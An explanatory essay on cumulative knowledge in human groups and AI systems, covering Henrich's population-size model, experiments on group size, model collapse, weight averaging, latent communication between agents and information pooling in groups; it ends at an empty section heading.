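When one member of a group finds a good solution, the others still have to learn it. People learn by imitation and teaching, which are slow and lose detail. The best-known theory of how human knowledge accumulates assumes this loss and derives from it how many people must be in contact with each other for a society to keep or improve its skills. AI systems can copy a skill without loss, so the assumption no longer holds for some kinds of knowledge, though it still does for others.

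### The collective brain

Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, argue that inventions come from the way people learn from one another, rather than from the brilliant individuals credited in popular history. They describe a society as a "collective brain" in which each person acts as a neuron. New ideas arise through luck, combinations of older ideas, and small improvements. Percy Spencer discovered the basis of the microwave oven when he noticed that radar had melted a chocolate bar in his pocket. At least 22 people had invented incandescent light bulbs before Edison and Swan. Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection after reading the same essays by Malthus and travelling among islands. Muthukrishna and Henrich admit that they chose these cases, and that nobody has yet studied a random sample of inventions.

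Muthukrishna and Henrich argue that innovation speeds up when people have more others to learn from, when they copy more accurately, and when their results vary more. Variation helps even though most departures from a working design make it worse, because a population can copy the few lucky mistakes and ignore the rest. But if everyone is in touch with everyone else, they may all copy the same person, which reduces variation. Muthukrishna and Henrich think real societies are too loosely connected for this to be a problem yet. A thousand AI instances that all read one shared file are much closer to having this problem.

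### Henrich's equation

The mathematical core of the theory comes from Henrich's *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). In his model, N learners each try to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most fall short, but a few do better than their teacher through luck or experiment. The results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. Its peak lies a distance α below the teacher's skill, and β sets how widely the learners' results spread.

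If the peak of one generation is at m, the expected skill of the best among N people is m + β(0.577 + ln N), where ln is the natural logarithm. The next generation copies that person, so its peak lies α lower, at m + β(0.577 + ln N) − α. The shape of the curve stays the same, which means the average moves exactly as far as the peak:

change in mean skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

Skill rises if the second term outweighs the first. Setting the change to zero and solving for N gives the smallest population that can maintain the skill:

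N* = e^(α/β − 0.577).

This is about 1,670 learners for a hard skill (α/β = 8) and about 4 for an easy one (α/β = 2). If the pool of learners shrinks from 4,000 to 1,000, the hard skill goes from gaining 0.9β per generation to losing 0.5β, while the easy skill still improves, but more slowly.

Henrich designed the model to explain Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, and when Europeans arrived its people had only about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Seven thousand years ago, stone tools outnumbered bone tools by 3 to 1 at the Rocky Cape site. Three thousand years later the ratio was 15 to 1, and then the bone tools vanished. The stone tools meanwhile improved slightly, as the equation allows for easier skills. Henrich estimated that Tasmania had about 800 effective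 learners, too few to maintain the hard skill in the example. He rejected climate as the explanation because the foragers of Tierra del Fuego, who lived further south in similar conditions, made bone-tipped arrows using seven tools and 14 steps.

### What the critics dispute

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute both the Tasmanian story and the equation. They argue that bone points are the only artefact the Tasmanians are known to have given up, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians kept making woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes, which are harder to make. If that is right, the Tasmanians lost a simple skill and kept complicated ones, the reverse of what the model predicts.

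They object to the equation's assumption about whom people copy. When simulated learners copy only their parents, or whatever most people do, skill no longer depends on population size. When they copy at random, skill depends on population size only within a certain range. Studies of small societies often find that children learn mainly from their parents. But four years earlier, the same lead author had concluded in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (Vaesen, 2012) that the model largely held up when he tested it with more conservative assumptions.

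Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, answered that the 2004 paper had already dealt with parents. If people copy the best person a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, the change in mean skill becomes

p[−α + β(0.577 + ln N)].

Any value of p above zero leaves the threshold where it was and only slows the change. They cite evidence that people first learn from their parents and then update what they learned by copying someone more successful, especially in skills where ability varies widely. A weakness of their equation is that it implies children who copy a parent lose no skill on average, while those who copy an expert lose α. If both kinds of copying lost skill, the threshold would rise. Both sides agree that nothing accumulates when p = 0, so having more people helps only if learners can tell who is better and copy them.

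The field evidence is mixed. Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, studied fishing tools on Pacific islands around the time of early European contact. According to the science writer Matt Ridley, they compared ten island groups and scored each tool by its number of working parts, so a stick for prying clams off a reef scored 1 and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever scored 16. Larger populations had more varied and more complex tools. Collard and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found the same among farmers and herders, even after allowing for environmental risk.

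Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population size alongside another possible cause, and only these two supported an effect of population size. Neither had allowed for specialisation, which tends to come with larger societies and could produce better tools by itself. Henrich and colleagues reply that the theory concerns the number of people who share information, whereas most of the negative studies used census figures for groups in close contact with their neighbours. That is a fair defence, but the theory will be hard to test until someone measures the contact between groups.

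### Arrowheads, fishing nets and paper planes

Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) tested the effect of group size by dividing 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 and 16, as Science News Explores describes in *Bigger groups make better tools*. Over 15 rounds of a computer game, each player drew an arrowhead or a fishing net, and after every round he saw his teammates' designs and scores. Most players' first tools were worse than those they had seen in a training video. In groups of 8 and 16, the final tools were at least as good as those in the video. The two sizes did about equally well, so the benefit of larger groups may level off.

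*Group size and cultural complexity* (Andersson and Read, 2014) reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had done worse. *Derex et al. reply* (Derex, 2014) estimated that a single player had an 80 percent chance of ending with the simpler arrowhead. That figure roughly predicts the number of groups in which nobody was still drawing nets. If each player has a 20 percent chance of still drawing nets, at least one will be doing so in 36 percent of pairs and 97 percent of groups of 16, even if nobody helps anyone. This is the same arithmetic as pass@n. The reply accepts that explanation and points out that larger samples are the main way group size is supposed to matter. The explanation also means that this part of the lesson is task-based and carries over to AI.

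In a later experiment, larger groups improved less than smaller ones. Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, had 543 students make paper planes. In chains of eight generations, each person studied the planes of one, two or four predecessors and then built one. The larger groups saw more varied planes, and their best early planes flew further. Yet flight distance rose by 1.21 metres among people who saw one plane, by a negligible 0.22 metres among those who saw two, and not at all among those who saw four. People who worked alone, building eight planes each, improved by 1.38 metres.

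Participants also copied less accurately when they saw more planes. Fay and colleagues suggest that seeing several designs at once overloaded working memory, which holds about four items. Participants had to look at every plane, including bad ones, whereas Derex's players could concentrate on the best. If memory was the cause, this lesson is member-based and should be weaker for AI, because a language model can have hundreds of designs and scores in its context. But the experiment did not test memory directly, and combining features of several planes could also have made the copies less alike.

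### Saved originals

Henrich notes that for perfect replication both α and β are zero. With those values, his equation gives a change of zero for any N. A skill stored in weights does not decay, however few instances use it, and it survives even when none are running. Griffiths remarks that being eaten by a tiger need not be bad for a system that can pass its data to another instance. Perfect copying does not improve the skill either, because each copy is only as good as the original.

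Progress therefore still needs variation, but a group that can save the original no longer has to risk it. Take the hard skill with α/β = 8 and a group of 100. If people can learn only from the best living practitioner, the equation gives a loss of 2.8β every generation. Now let 100 AI instances each try to vary a saved solution, with the same distribution of results, and replace it only if an attempt is better. The chance that a single attempt beats the original is

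1 − exp(−e^(−α/β)),

which comes to about 1 in 3,000. At least one of the 100 attempts succeeds in about one round in thirty. In all the other rounds the group keeps what it had. The same distribution of mistakes that makes a human group of this size forget the skill gives the AI group slow progress, and the population threshold disappears.

People have a weaker version of this. Books, drawings and old tools preserve a lot of knowledge, although written instructions for making a bone-tipped arrow leave out much of the maker's manual skill.

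As in any search for rare right answers, the gain depends on how accurate the checker is. If it wrongly accepts even one failure in a thousand, it will let through about three bad replacements for each good one, and the saved solution will get worse. Even where AI systems can copy easily, they therefore still face the old problem of knowing whom to copy.

Selecting the best attempt also helps only if the attempts differ. If their results follow a bell curve and correlate at ρ, the shared part raises or lowers all of them equally, so the expected lead of the best attempt over the average is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.5, the lead falls by 29 percent. The same correlation hurts averaging much more, because 100 members then do only about as well as 2 independent ones.

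### Models, instances and pooled experience

Copying AI can refer to operations that differ greatly in difficulty, and people who discuss it often conflate them. Copying a trained model duplicates the skills in its weights but does not provide any local knowledge.

Copying an instance together with its context also copies what it has learned on the job. An engineer can let one instance study a company's software, save its context, and start fifty instances from that point. All fifty begin with the same knowledge of the software and then diverge. A firm cannot copy an employee's knowledge this way. The size of the context and the computation needed to process it limit how much can be passed on. Another model can read the same context as text but may draw different conclusions from it.

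Merging is the hard operation. Suppose the fifty instances have spent a week on different parts of the software and the owner wants one instance that knows everything they found out. Their contexts contain repetition, contradictions and abandoned ideas, and there is no simple way to combine them. The joint record can also be very long. If a thousand instances each read 100,000 tokens, it has 100 million, and an instance that read all of it would process a thousand times as much text as any of the others did. Something has to select and summarise the material, and summarising loses detail much as teaching does, so merging reintroduces α.

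In 2026, AI agents usually pass on what they have learned through a shared memory file. They write notes on a project, and later instances read them before starting work. This works across many sessions and even across different models, and people can inspect and correct the notes. But the notes contain only what an agent could put into words and chose to record, and any mistake in them spreads to every instance that reads them.

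To retrain a model, developers collect records of agents' work, score the results, and train new weights on the successful attempts. Genewein and colleagues consider it plausible that AI systems already help produce better training data for their successors this way. They also expect that data generated by models acting in simulations and in the real world may make up for a shortage of good human text. These lessons reach other users only when the developer releases a new version, and much of the data agents handle belongs to customers who do not want it used for training.

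Continual learning would shorten the delay by changing a model's weights while it works. Researchers have pursued it for decades without making it routine. New training can overwrite old skills, which is called catastrophic forgetting. A bad lesson could also reach every copy before anyone noticed. Developers can also average the weight changes of separately trained copies, though the bandwidth between machines limits this.

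So copying a model is exact and routine, copying an instance is exact within one model, and merging is partial and slow. Exact copying also usually fails when a developer changes the architecture, because the old weights don't fit the new network. The new model has to learn from data again, some of which the old model may have generated. Learning from the old model's output is a form of teaching, though far faster than human teaching.

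### Could whole firms be copied?

The most ambitious claims about copying concern organisations. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) imagines companies staffed entirely by AIs that can do almost any human job. He argues that such a firm could copy its best engineer a million times, or copy a successful team, with its mix of complementary skills, to work on a thousand projects. A central model would send out specialised copies of itself and then absorb what they had learned. Patel is 25 percent confident that this roughly describes such firms.

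Patel takes the contrast with human firms from the essayist Gwern Branwen, who asks why excellent corporations do not clone themselves and take over every market. Branwen answers that corporations are made of people, who cannot be copied, so a firm may fail even to reproduce itself from one decade to the next. Evolution needs variation, selection and inheritance. Companies vary, and bankruptcy selects among them, but a successful company has no reliable way to pass on what made it succeed. Patel argues that AI firms would have a reliable way to do this.

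Franchise chains show that Branwen's point has exceptions. They copy recipes, layouts and manuals into thousands of branches, but they cannot copy staff, so each branch must hire and train its own. They do best where the work needs little personal judgment. A firm of AIs could extend the same method to work that needs a lot of judgment. This part of Patel's argument is strong because it requires only copying models and instances, which already works.

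Selection among firms is more doubtful. Suppose an investor starts 1,000 equally good firms, each with an even chance of making a profit in any year. After ten years, about one of them will have made a profit every year. If the investor copies that firm a thousand times, the copies will do no better than the original thousand, because the firm was only lucky. Exact copying preserves whatever made a firm succeed without showing what that was. Patel recognises part of the problem. Following Branwen, he writes that a firm's internal planning needs a slower outside check, which profits and losses provide.

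A team's success also depends on its circumstances. A thousand copies of the team behind the first good online payment company would enter a market that already has one. Their skills might still suit other projects, but the team's record is weaker evidence of how well they would do there.

Patel draws on Henrich's work to argue that AI firms would innovate faster because they combine enormous populations with perfect transfer of knowledge. Perfect transfer spreads innovations and also spares each new worker the years people need to reach the frontier of a field. Population size matters less in Henrich's equation than Patel suggests, because it enters as ln N, which only doubles, from 6.9 to 13.8, when the number of learners grows from a thousand to a million. Combining ideas may bring larger gains, and Muthukrishna and Henrich cite evidence that patents rise more than proportionally with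 the size of a city. However, this may be partly because inventive people move to cities, and a million copies of one engineer would have fewer different ideas to combine than a million people.

The weakest part of Patel's argument is his account of merging what the copies have learned. He expects copies to exchange their internal states directly, with "approximately no miscommunication, ever again", and everything that millions of them know to receive due consideration. Even if the transfer were perfect, a central model would still need a way to select which of a million conflicting reports to rely on, and current methods do this by leaving out most of the material.

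### Training on the output of models

A central model that repeatedly learns from its own copies could also lose variety. If one text in a collection of 1,000 contains an unusual idea, a model might learn that proportion exactly and write 1,000 new texts, which become the only training material for its successor. The chance that none of the new texts contains the idea is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 percent. In that case, the successor has nowhere to learn it from. A rare craft can be lost in the same way. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size and cultural complexity*, a simulation study of toolmaking, notes that small populations are more likely to lose a technology because fewer people know each tool.

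Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated the effect in language models in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each successor on text from the one before. Rare material disappeared first, and later generations drifted into repetitive nonsense. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval church towers had turned into a list of jackrabbits. Keeping a tenth of the original data in each round greatly reduced the damage.

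Later work showed that collapse depends heavily on discarding the old data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser and colleagues, 2024) compared replacing the data in each generation with adding the new data to the old. In a simple, exactly solvable statistical model, replacement made the error grow with every generation, while accumulation kept it below about 1.64 times the error of the first generation. Language models and image generators showed the same contrast. Developers who keep their archives can add new data to the old, so the 2024 collapse result applies to a practice they can easily avoid.

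Keeping old data limits the decline, but improvement requires selecting the better examples. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), Yunzhen Feng and colleagues trained models on synthetic solutions to matrix problems and on synthetic news summaries, and found that filtering the data with even an imperfect checker could prevent the decline. Both sides of the Tasmanian dispute likewise accept that copying leads to improvement only when learners prefer the better examples. Selection also explains how models can gain from training on their own output in mathematics and programming, where tests discard most of the errors first.

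Selection also reduces variety when a filter rewards one style of solution over others. In open-ended writing, where no test can determine which of two metaphors is right, a filter may favour what is already common. A firm like Patel's could guard against this by keeping its old versions and the raw records of its copies' work, and by letting some teams develop separately before merging what they have learned. It would also need new evidence from customers and experiments, since copies can't learn from each other what none of them knows.

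## Communication bandwidth: how much one member can pass to another

Bandwidth is the amount of information one member can send to another per unit of time. It is very low between people, which is one reason human groups find it hard to pool what their members know. Bandwidth between two computers in the same building can be billions of times higher. But more bandwidth helps a group only when low bandwidth was limiting it, and often the limit is something else.

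A lorry full of hard drives has enormous bandwidth but a long delay, because the first byte arrives hours after the lorry sets off. A bad phone line may carry every word without delay but lose fidelity, turning "fifteen" into "fifty". If a director gets a thousand-page report promptly and intact, but only an hour before a meeting, the limit is the receiver's capacity, because the director has time to use only a few pages.

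### Speech and file transfer

Languages differ in how much information a syllable carries, and people speak faster in languages whose syllables carry less. CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a press release from the French national research centre, summarises a study of 17 languages by Christophe Coupé and colleagues (2019). A syllable carries between 5 and 8 bits, where 5 bits means that it is as hard to guess as one of 32 equally likely options. Speech conveys information at nearly the same rate in every language studied, about 39 bits a second.

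A model with a trillion weights, each stored in 16 bits, takes up 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. Reading that file aloud at 39 bits a second would take about 13,000 years, while a link that carries 100 gigabits a second would deliver it in under three minutes. The comparison is somewhat unfair to people, because the speech rate includes only information that a listener could not have guessed, while a file of weights may contain a lot of redundancy. But even compressed to a hundredth of its size, the file would take about 130 years to read aloud.

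People achieve a lot with 39 bits a second because they already share so much knowledge. A friend who hears the three words "the usual place" knows which café, which street and probably which table. Two instances of one model share all their general knowledge, so they can also leave most things unsaid.

They still have to communicate the rest, and at work they mostly do so in text. Yingzhuo Liu (2026) points out in *Beyond tokens* that a token can carry at most 15 to 17 bits, because a model chooses each one from a fixed vocabulary. Ordinary text is predictable, so the real figure is lower. If it is 4 bits and an instance writes 100 tokens a second, the instance sends 400 bits a second, which is about ten times the rate of speech but a tiny fraction of what the cable could carry.

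### Averaging what copies learn

The best-known argument about machine bandwidth concerns training. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton contrasts analog hardware, such as a brain, with digital hardware. What an analog system knows depends on the quirks of its own parts, so another system can acquire that knowledge only by learning to imitate its outputs, which he calls a slow and painful process. Digital computers can run exactly the same model on many machines, so thousands of copies can study different data and share what they have learned by averaging the changes to their weights. Hinton says this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

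The procedure works in rounds:

1. All K copies start with the same weights, w.
2. Each copy reads a different batch of data and calculates how to change every weight so as to reduce its errors on that batch. Call the list of changes from copy i gᵢ.
3. The copies exchange their lists and compute the average, ḡ = (g₁ + … + g_K) / K.
4. Every copy adds ḡ to w. All the copies are identical again, and the next round begins.

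If one of two copies calculates that a weight should rise by 0.4 and the other that it should fall by 0.2, both raise it by the average, 0.1. When the batches are the same size, the average change ḡ is exactly what a single copy would have calculated from all the data together, because the error on the combined data is the average of the errors on the batches, and the slope of an average is the average of the slopes. A thousand copies therefore get through a thousand times as much data in the same time, though a single copy could learn the same things if it had a thousand times as long.

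The copies must start each round with the same weights. Suppose one unit in a small network detects cats and another detects dogs, while in a second network the two units have swapped roles. Both networks work, but averaging them unit by unit gives two units that each half detect cats and half detect dogs, and the resulting network is useless. Two brains would have this problem in an extreme form because they grew separately, even if someone could read out every connection.

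The copies also need tight coordination and very fast links. With a trillion weights, each copy's list of changes is another two terabytes, and training takes a great many rounds. Developers can reduce the traffic by letting copies work alone for longer between rounds. But each copy then calculates its changes from a different starting point, so the average becomes less exact, and after a long separation, averaging can spoil what the copies have learned.

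Averaging also dilutes rare lessons. If only one copy in a thousand comes across a fact, averaging shrinks the change that copy calculates to a thousandth of its size, so the model may barely learn the fact. This falls far short of the complete sharing that Bostrom imagined.

Hinton's argument therefore holds for copies in training, and the lesson that knowledge spreads only as fast as people can teach does not apply to them. Genewein and colleagues likewise list sharing averaged updates among the advantages of digital intelligence, though only between instances of the same kind. The argument applies much less to agents at work, because their weights stay fixed and they have to share what they find out in some other way.

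### Passing internal states instead of text

A model calculates far more than it writes. For each token they read, most models produce two lists of numbers in every layer, called keys and values. The model uses the keys to find which earlier tokens matter to the current one, and the values hold the information it takes from those tokens. It stores both in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. Another instance with the same weights can load this cache and continue as if it had read the text itself.

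Yingzhuo Liu estimates that the internal state behind a single token has a raw capacity of over 40,000 bits, thousands of times more than the token itself. Raw capacity is a poor measure of how much useful information agents pass to each other. A photograph of a page, similarly, takes up far more bits than the words on it.

In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) connected pairs of different models. Different models store information in different forms, so the researchers trained a small network to translate the sender's cache and add it to the receiver's. With a very small receiver of 0.6 billion weights, this method scored 3.1 to 5.4 percentage points higher than exchanging text and was about 2.5 times as fast. In one test, the sender took 1.3 seconds to write an 80-token message, while merging the caches took 0.09 seconds.

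The richer message was probably not the main cause of the higher scores. Fu and colleagues also connected the receiver to a copy of itself, which had no new knowledge to add. The receiver averaged 41.5 percent across four tests after ordinary training on the same data, 46.4 percent when connected to its copy and 48.0 percent when connected to the other model. So about three-quarters of the improvement came without a second source of knowledge.

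Agents that are copies of one model can pass their internal states to each other directly, without a translator. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes LatentMAS, a system in which a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work in turn. Each agent reasons by feeding its last internal state back in as its next input, then passes its whole cache to the next agent. Only the solver writes text. On average, this chain was 2.8 percent more accurate than the same chain using text. A second version, in which specialists report to a summariser, was 4.6 percent more accurate than its text equivalent. Both versions were at least four times as fast as their text equivalents and wrote 71 to 84 percent fewer tokens.

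These gains depend heavily on the model. In *StateBridge*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran LatentMAS on OLMo3-7B, a model from a different family. LatentMAS averaged 55.1 percent, while agents using text averaged 73.9. Their own method sends much less. It takes the final internal states for the last 64 tokens of a message, then rotates and rescales them to resemble the inputs the model learned to read. It averaged 76.7 percent on OLMo3-7B and had the best or joint best score in 22 of 26 comparisons across four models.

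Whole caches are very large. In tests by Liao, Smieszek and Ge (2026), in *Selective and Hybrid-State Communication for Latent Multi-Agent Systems*, LatentMAS passed on 151 to 310 megabytes per problem, which is about 147 kilobytes for each position in the cache. The same token takes up about 4 bytes as text. Yingzhuo Liu gives a condition for when the transfer is worthwhile:

time saved > setup time + S/B + alignment time + loading time,

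where S is the size of the message and B the bandwidth. Suppose that passing on a cache of 151 megabytes saves an agent ten seconds of writing. At 10 gigabits a second, the transfer takes 0.12 seconds and is clearly worthwhile. Over a home connection at 100 megabits a second it takes 12 seconds, and text would have been faster.

Comparing a team with one that uses text also doesn't show whether a team was needed. Liao and colleagues built a second system, HyLaMAS, for newer models that keep part of their memory in another form. It was 1.16 to 2.78 times as fast as a team using text. But with the largest model they tried, a single instance scored higher than the HyLaMAS team on four of the six tests, and took less time on all four. They used only 100 questions per test, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

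Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, tested whether the receiver uses the content of the sender's message. As a placebo, they substituted a message that the same sender had produced for a different question. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the real message raised a small model's accuracy by 15 percentage points compared with no message, and the placebo raised it by 8.3, so more than half of the benefit did not come from information about the problem. On easier arithmetic, the placebo lowered accuracy by 6.2 points, and the correct content recovered 5.2 of them. Someone who compared only the real message with no message would have seen a one-point loss and concluded that the message did almost nothing.

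These experiments on small open models show that passing internal states often saves time. They give much weaker evidence that it lets instances share information that text cannot express. Unlike text, internal states are lists of numbers that people cannot read. Yingzhuo Liu therefore favours text wherever people need to check the work, or a short readable message sent along with the internal state.

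### When reading becomes the limit

Suppose 100 agents each write 1,000 tokens and every agent reads what all the others have written. Each one reads 99,000 tokens, so together they read 9.9 million tokens in order to share 100,000. In general, n agents that each write m tokens read

n(n − 1)m

tokens in total, which is 2m times the number of links that Brooks counted between members of a team. With 1,000 agents the total is 999 million, and each agent has nearly a million tokens to read. Sending the text is trivial by comparison. The 100,000 tokens from the smaller group take up about 400 kilobytes, which an office network delivers in a fraction of a second.

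Copies of one model can avoid much of this processing in a way that people cannot. One instance can read the shared file and save its cache, and the other 99 can load the cache instead of reading the file. The group then processes about 100,000 tokens of shared text, a hundredth of the original total. For the model that Liao and colleagues measured, the cache would be 14.7 gigabytes, which is manageable inside a data centre. RelayCaching, one of the systems in Yingzhuo Liu's survey, reuses over 80 percent of the cache from one agent's output when the next agent reads it, which cuts the wait before the next agent starts its answer by a factor of up to 4.7.

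Loading a cache replaces only the first reading. Each time an instance writes a token, it still has to pick out what matters from everything in its context. In the standard design, it compares the new token with all the earlier ones, so each token takes more computation as the context grows. Qwen3.5, the model family Liao and colleagues used for HyLaMAS, reduces this computation by combining standard layers with layers that keep a running summary of fixed size. Because its size is fixed, the summary must leave out more as the text gets longer.

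A model may also use a long text less well than a short one, even if it has the capacity to read all of it. Fu and colleagues tested two very small models on questions about documents. One model's score fell from 30.5 percent on texts of up to 4,000 tokens to 26.0 percent on texts of more than 8,000, and the other's fell from 24.9 to 16.4 percent. The questions about longer documents may have been harder, and deployed models are far more capable, so these figures don't show how large the problem is for deployed models. Genewein and colleagues, writing in 2026, still list nearly unlimited context as something researchers are trying to add.

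### Fewer layers of management

Genewein and colleagues expect high bandwidth to change how AI groups organise. In human organisations, they argue, slow communication limits how much the centre can know and often forces information through many layers of management. AI groups could gather information and plan more centrally, and an AI chief executive might be able to talk to every employee. Dwarkesh Patel imagines something similar at Google. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, now sees mostly filtered reports and dashboards, but AI copies of him could replace all 30,000 middle managers, review every piece of code and answer every customer.

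A simple calculation shows how far this could go. If each manager can read reports from s people, a firm with N workers needs about

ln N / ln s

levels of management, rounded up and including the chief executive. With 100,000 workers and s = 10, that is five levels. If everyone writes a daily report of 1,000 tokens, the workers produce 100 million tokens and the chief executive reads 10,000 of them, already boiled down four times. Now let every manager read a million tokens a day, so that s = 1,000. Two levels are enough, with 100 managers under the chief executive. Those managers can write 10,000 tokens each, which brings the chief executive's reading to a million tokens, or 1 percent of what the workers wrote.

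So a hundredfold increase in reading removes three of the five levels. But even this chief executive relies on other people to decide what to include. Reading everything would take another hundredfold increase, and more in a bigger firm.

An AI chief executive could talk to every employee because it can be copied, not because it has more bandwidth. At ten minutes each, conversations with 100,000 employees would take a person more than eight working years, but 100,000 instances of an AI could hold them all in ten minutes. Afterwards, no instance would know what the others had heard, and their records would be as hard to merge as those of any other copies. Patel's copies of Pichai would therefore still be middle managers who summarise for the level above, although they might agree more often than human managers do about what is important.

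A manager can supervise only a limited number of people, largely because one person can read, hear and remember only so much. This limit is considerably weaker for AI, which can take in more as its context and budget grow. Hierarchies also settle disputes and divide up work, so more bandwidth alone would not make them disappear.

The lesson that reports lose substance as they move up a hierarchy also applies less to AI, because AI agents can keep the full record of their work at little cost. When a human manager condenses ten reports into one, the omitted details may survive only in the memory of someone who later forgets them or leaves. An AI agent's summary can link to the original record, so an AI chief executive that doubts a figure can check the source in seconds. But the summary still determines which figures the executive sees and might question, so a problem that no one reports upwards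 can go unnoticed even when the archive is complete.

### The case for a narrow channel

High bandwidth may have a drawback if, as Neil Lawrence argues, slow communication forced people to form compact, general ideas. His "embodiment factor" is the ratio of how fast a mind can process information internally to how fast it can receive and send it. The ratio is high for people, who can think a great deal about each thing they say or hear, and low for machines.

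The argument is plausible, but it holds only if the narrow channel is the main source of abstraction. Machines are under other pressures to simplify. A network has a limited number of weights, so it cannot store all its training data word for word, and every token it processes costs money. Griffiths traced the habit of breaking problems into parts to limited computation, and wider channels do not remove that limit. A fair test would train two groups of models that differ only in the bandwidth between members and compare the concepts they form.

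Patel expects AI copies to exchange internal states with almost no misunderstanding. But in a footnote to the same essay, he suggests that AI firms may want to keep communication in discrete tokens (not necessarily words from a human language), because having to compress information turns it into insight. He compares this to an autoencoder, a network that learns to squeeze data through a narrow middle layer and rebuild them on the other side. He adds that human leaders also have to force people to keep things simple.

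Discrete tokens also stop small errors from building up. If noise slightly shifts a model's internal state, the model will usually still output the same token, so the next instance doesn't receive the noise. When instances pass raw internal states instead, they pass the noise along too. Zou and colleagues found that internal states drifted away from the inputs their models had learned to process, and that correcting this drift raised accuracy by 2.3 to 5.3 percent on three tests.

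The success of Peng and colleagues' 64-token messages is some evidence that sending less can work better, but it doesn't show that a narrow channel produces new ideas. *The Tower of Babel in artificial intelligence* (Salahshour, 2026) reports the best controlled test of very narrow channels. Two image classifiers each received a different part or description of a handwritten digit, and each could send only two bits to a receiver that identified the digit. Two bits allow four messages, so some of the ten digits had to share a message. When Salahshour designed the two codes separately, they often made the same distinctions. When he designed them together, digits that shared a message in one code had different messages in the other, and the 16 possible pairs of messages were enough to tell all ten digits apart. Accuracy rose by 18 to 23 percentage points.

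A simple convention achieved about half of that gain without training the senders. The digits were arranged in a grid, and one sender reported the row and the other the column. Organisations do something similar when they give each department its own form to fill in. This lesson is task-based and applies to AI agents whenever the reader has room for only a short message from each.

Even a well-designed pair of senders did not always beat a single sender with all the bits. Two senders sharing four bits have 16 possible joint messages, the same number as one sender with four bits, so a partner helps only by supplying evidence that the first sender lacks. On photographs of digits cut in half, two senders sharing six bits made about half as many errors as the best single sender. But on encyclopedia articles cut in half, with 70 possible topics, two senders with three bits each were 9.7 percentage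 points less accurate than one sender with six.

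## When members should talk and when they should work apart

Group members who talk before they decide can pool what each one knows, but talking also makes their opinions more alike, which lowers the group's effective size. Psychologists have studied both effects in people for decades, and several of their experiments now have close counterparts with AI agents.

### Private facts that never come up

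Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to pick the best of three invented candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C had four of each. In some groups, every member read everything. In others, every member read all of B's good points, but A's good points and B's bad points were split among the members, so each read only two of A's good points and one of B's bad points. Each member therefore had reason to prefer B, although the group together had enough information to see that A was better. Psychologists use the term "hidden profile" for a task in which each member has only some of the facts needed for the right answer.

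Fully informed groups chose candidate A 83 percent of the time, according to a textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong. When the facts were divided among members, groups tended to choose whichever candidate had the most support before the discussion. Members' recall afterwards suggested that the discussion had preserved their one-sided views of the candidates.

Stasser and Titus gave two reasons to expect this. One is almost pure arithmetic. Suppose each member mentions any given fact they know with probability p. A fact known to one member then comes up with probability p, and a fact known to all n comes up with probability

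1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

which is the formula for pass@n again. With four members and p = 0.3, a shared fact has a 76 percent chance of entering the discussion and a private one 30 percent. The other reason is that people argue for the option they already prefer, so they leave out facts that count against it.

The finding has held up well. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) pooled 65 studies of hidden profiles and, according to Han's *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026), found that groups talked much more about shared facts than private ones and solved far fewer problems than fully informed groups. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) asked groups of three to work out which of two professors someone had nominated for a teaching award. Only the amount of private information that members discussed affected the quality of their decisions, so time spent on shared facts did no direct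 harm. According to the University of Kansas textbook chapter *Shared Information Bias*, the bias towards shared facts is stronger when members want to finish quickly and when the question is a matter of judgment.

### Estimates that drift together

Talking can do a different kind of harm when everyone has roughly the same information. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz and colleagues, 2011), 144 people answered factual questions five times in a row. Between attempts they saw the average of the others' answers, all of the answers, or nothing, depending on the condition. Even the mild influence of seeing others' answers pulled the estimates together without making the group's average more accurate.

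An identity that holds for any set of guesses explains how people can improve while the group does not:

(average guess − truth)² = average of (guess − truth)² − variance of the guesses.

Suppose three people guess that a 100-metre bridge is 80, 100 and 150 metres long. Their average is 110. If they compare notes and all settle on 110, the average squared error of their guesses falls, but only by as much as the variance does, and the group's average is still 10 metres out. Before they talked, the range of their guesses included the true length; now all three give the same wrong number. Lorenz and colleagues also found that as people's estimates converged, the range became a worse guide to the truth and people became more confident, although the group had not become more accurate.

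Influence can change a group's average estimate. The average moves towards the truth if people give more weight to members who know more, but it may move away if they give more weight to the loudest. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012), a simulation study that reproduced the earlier results, concluded that influence can't be called good or bad in general, because its effect depends on how varied and accurate the initial estimates are.

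### Sparse and dense networks

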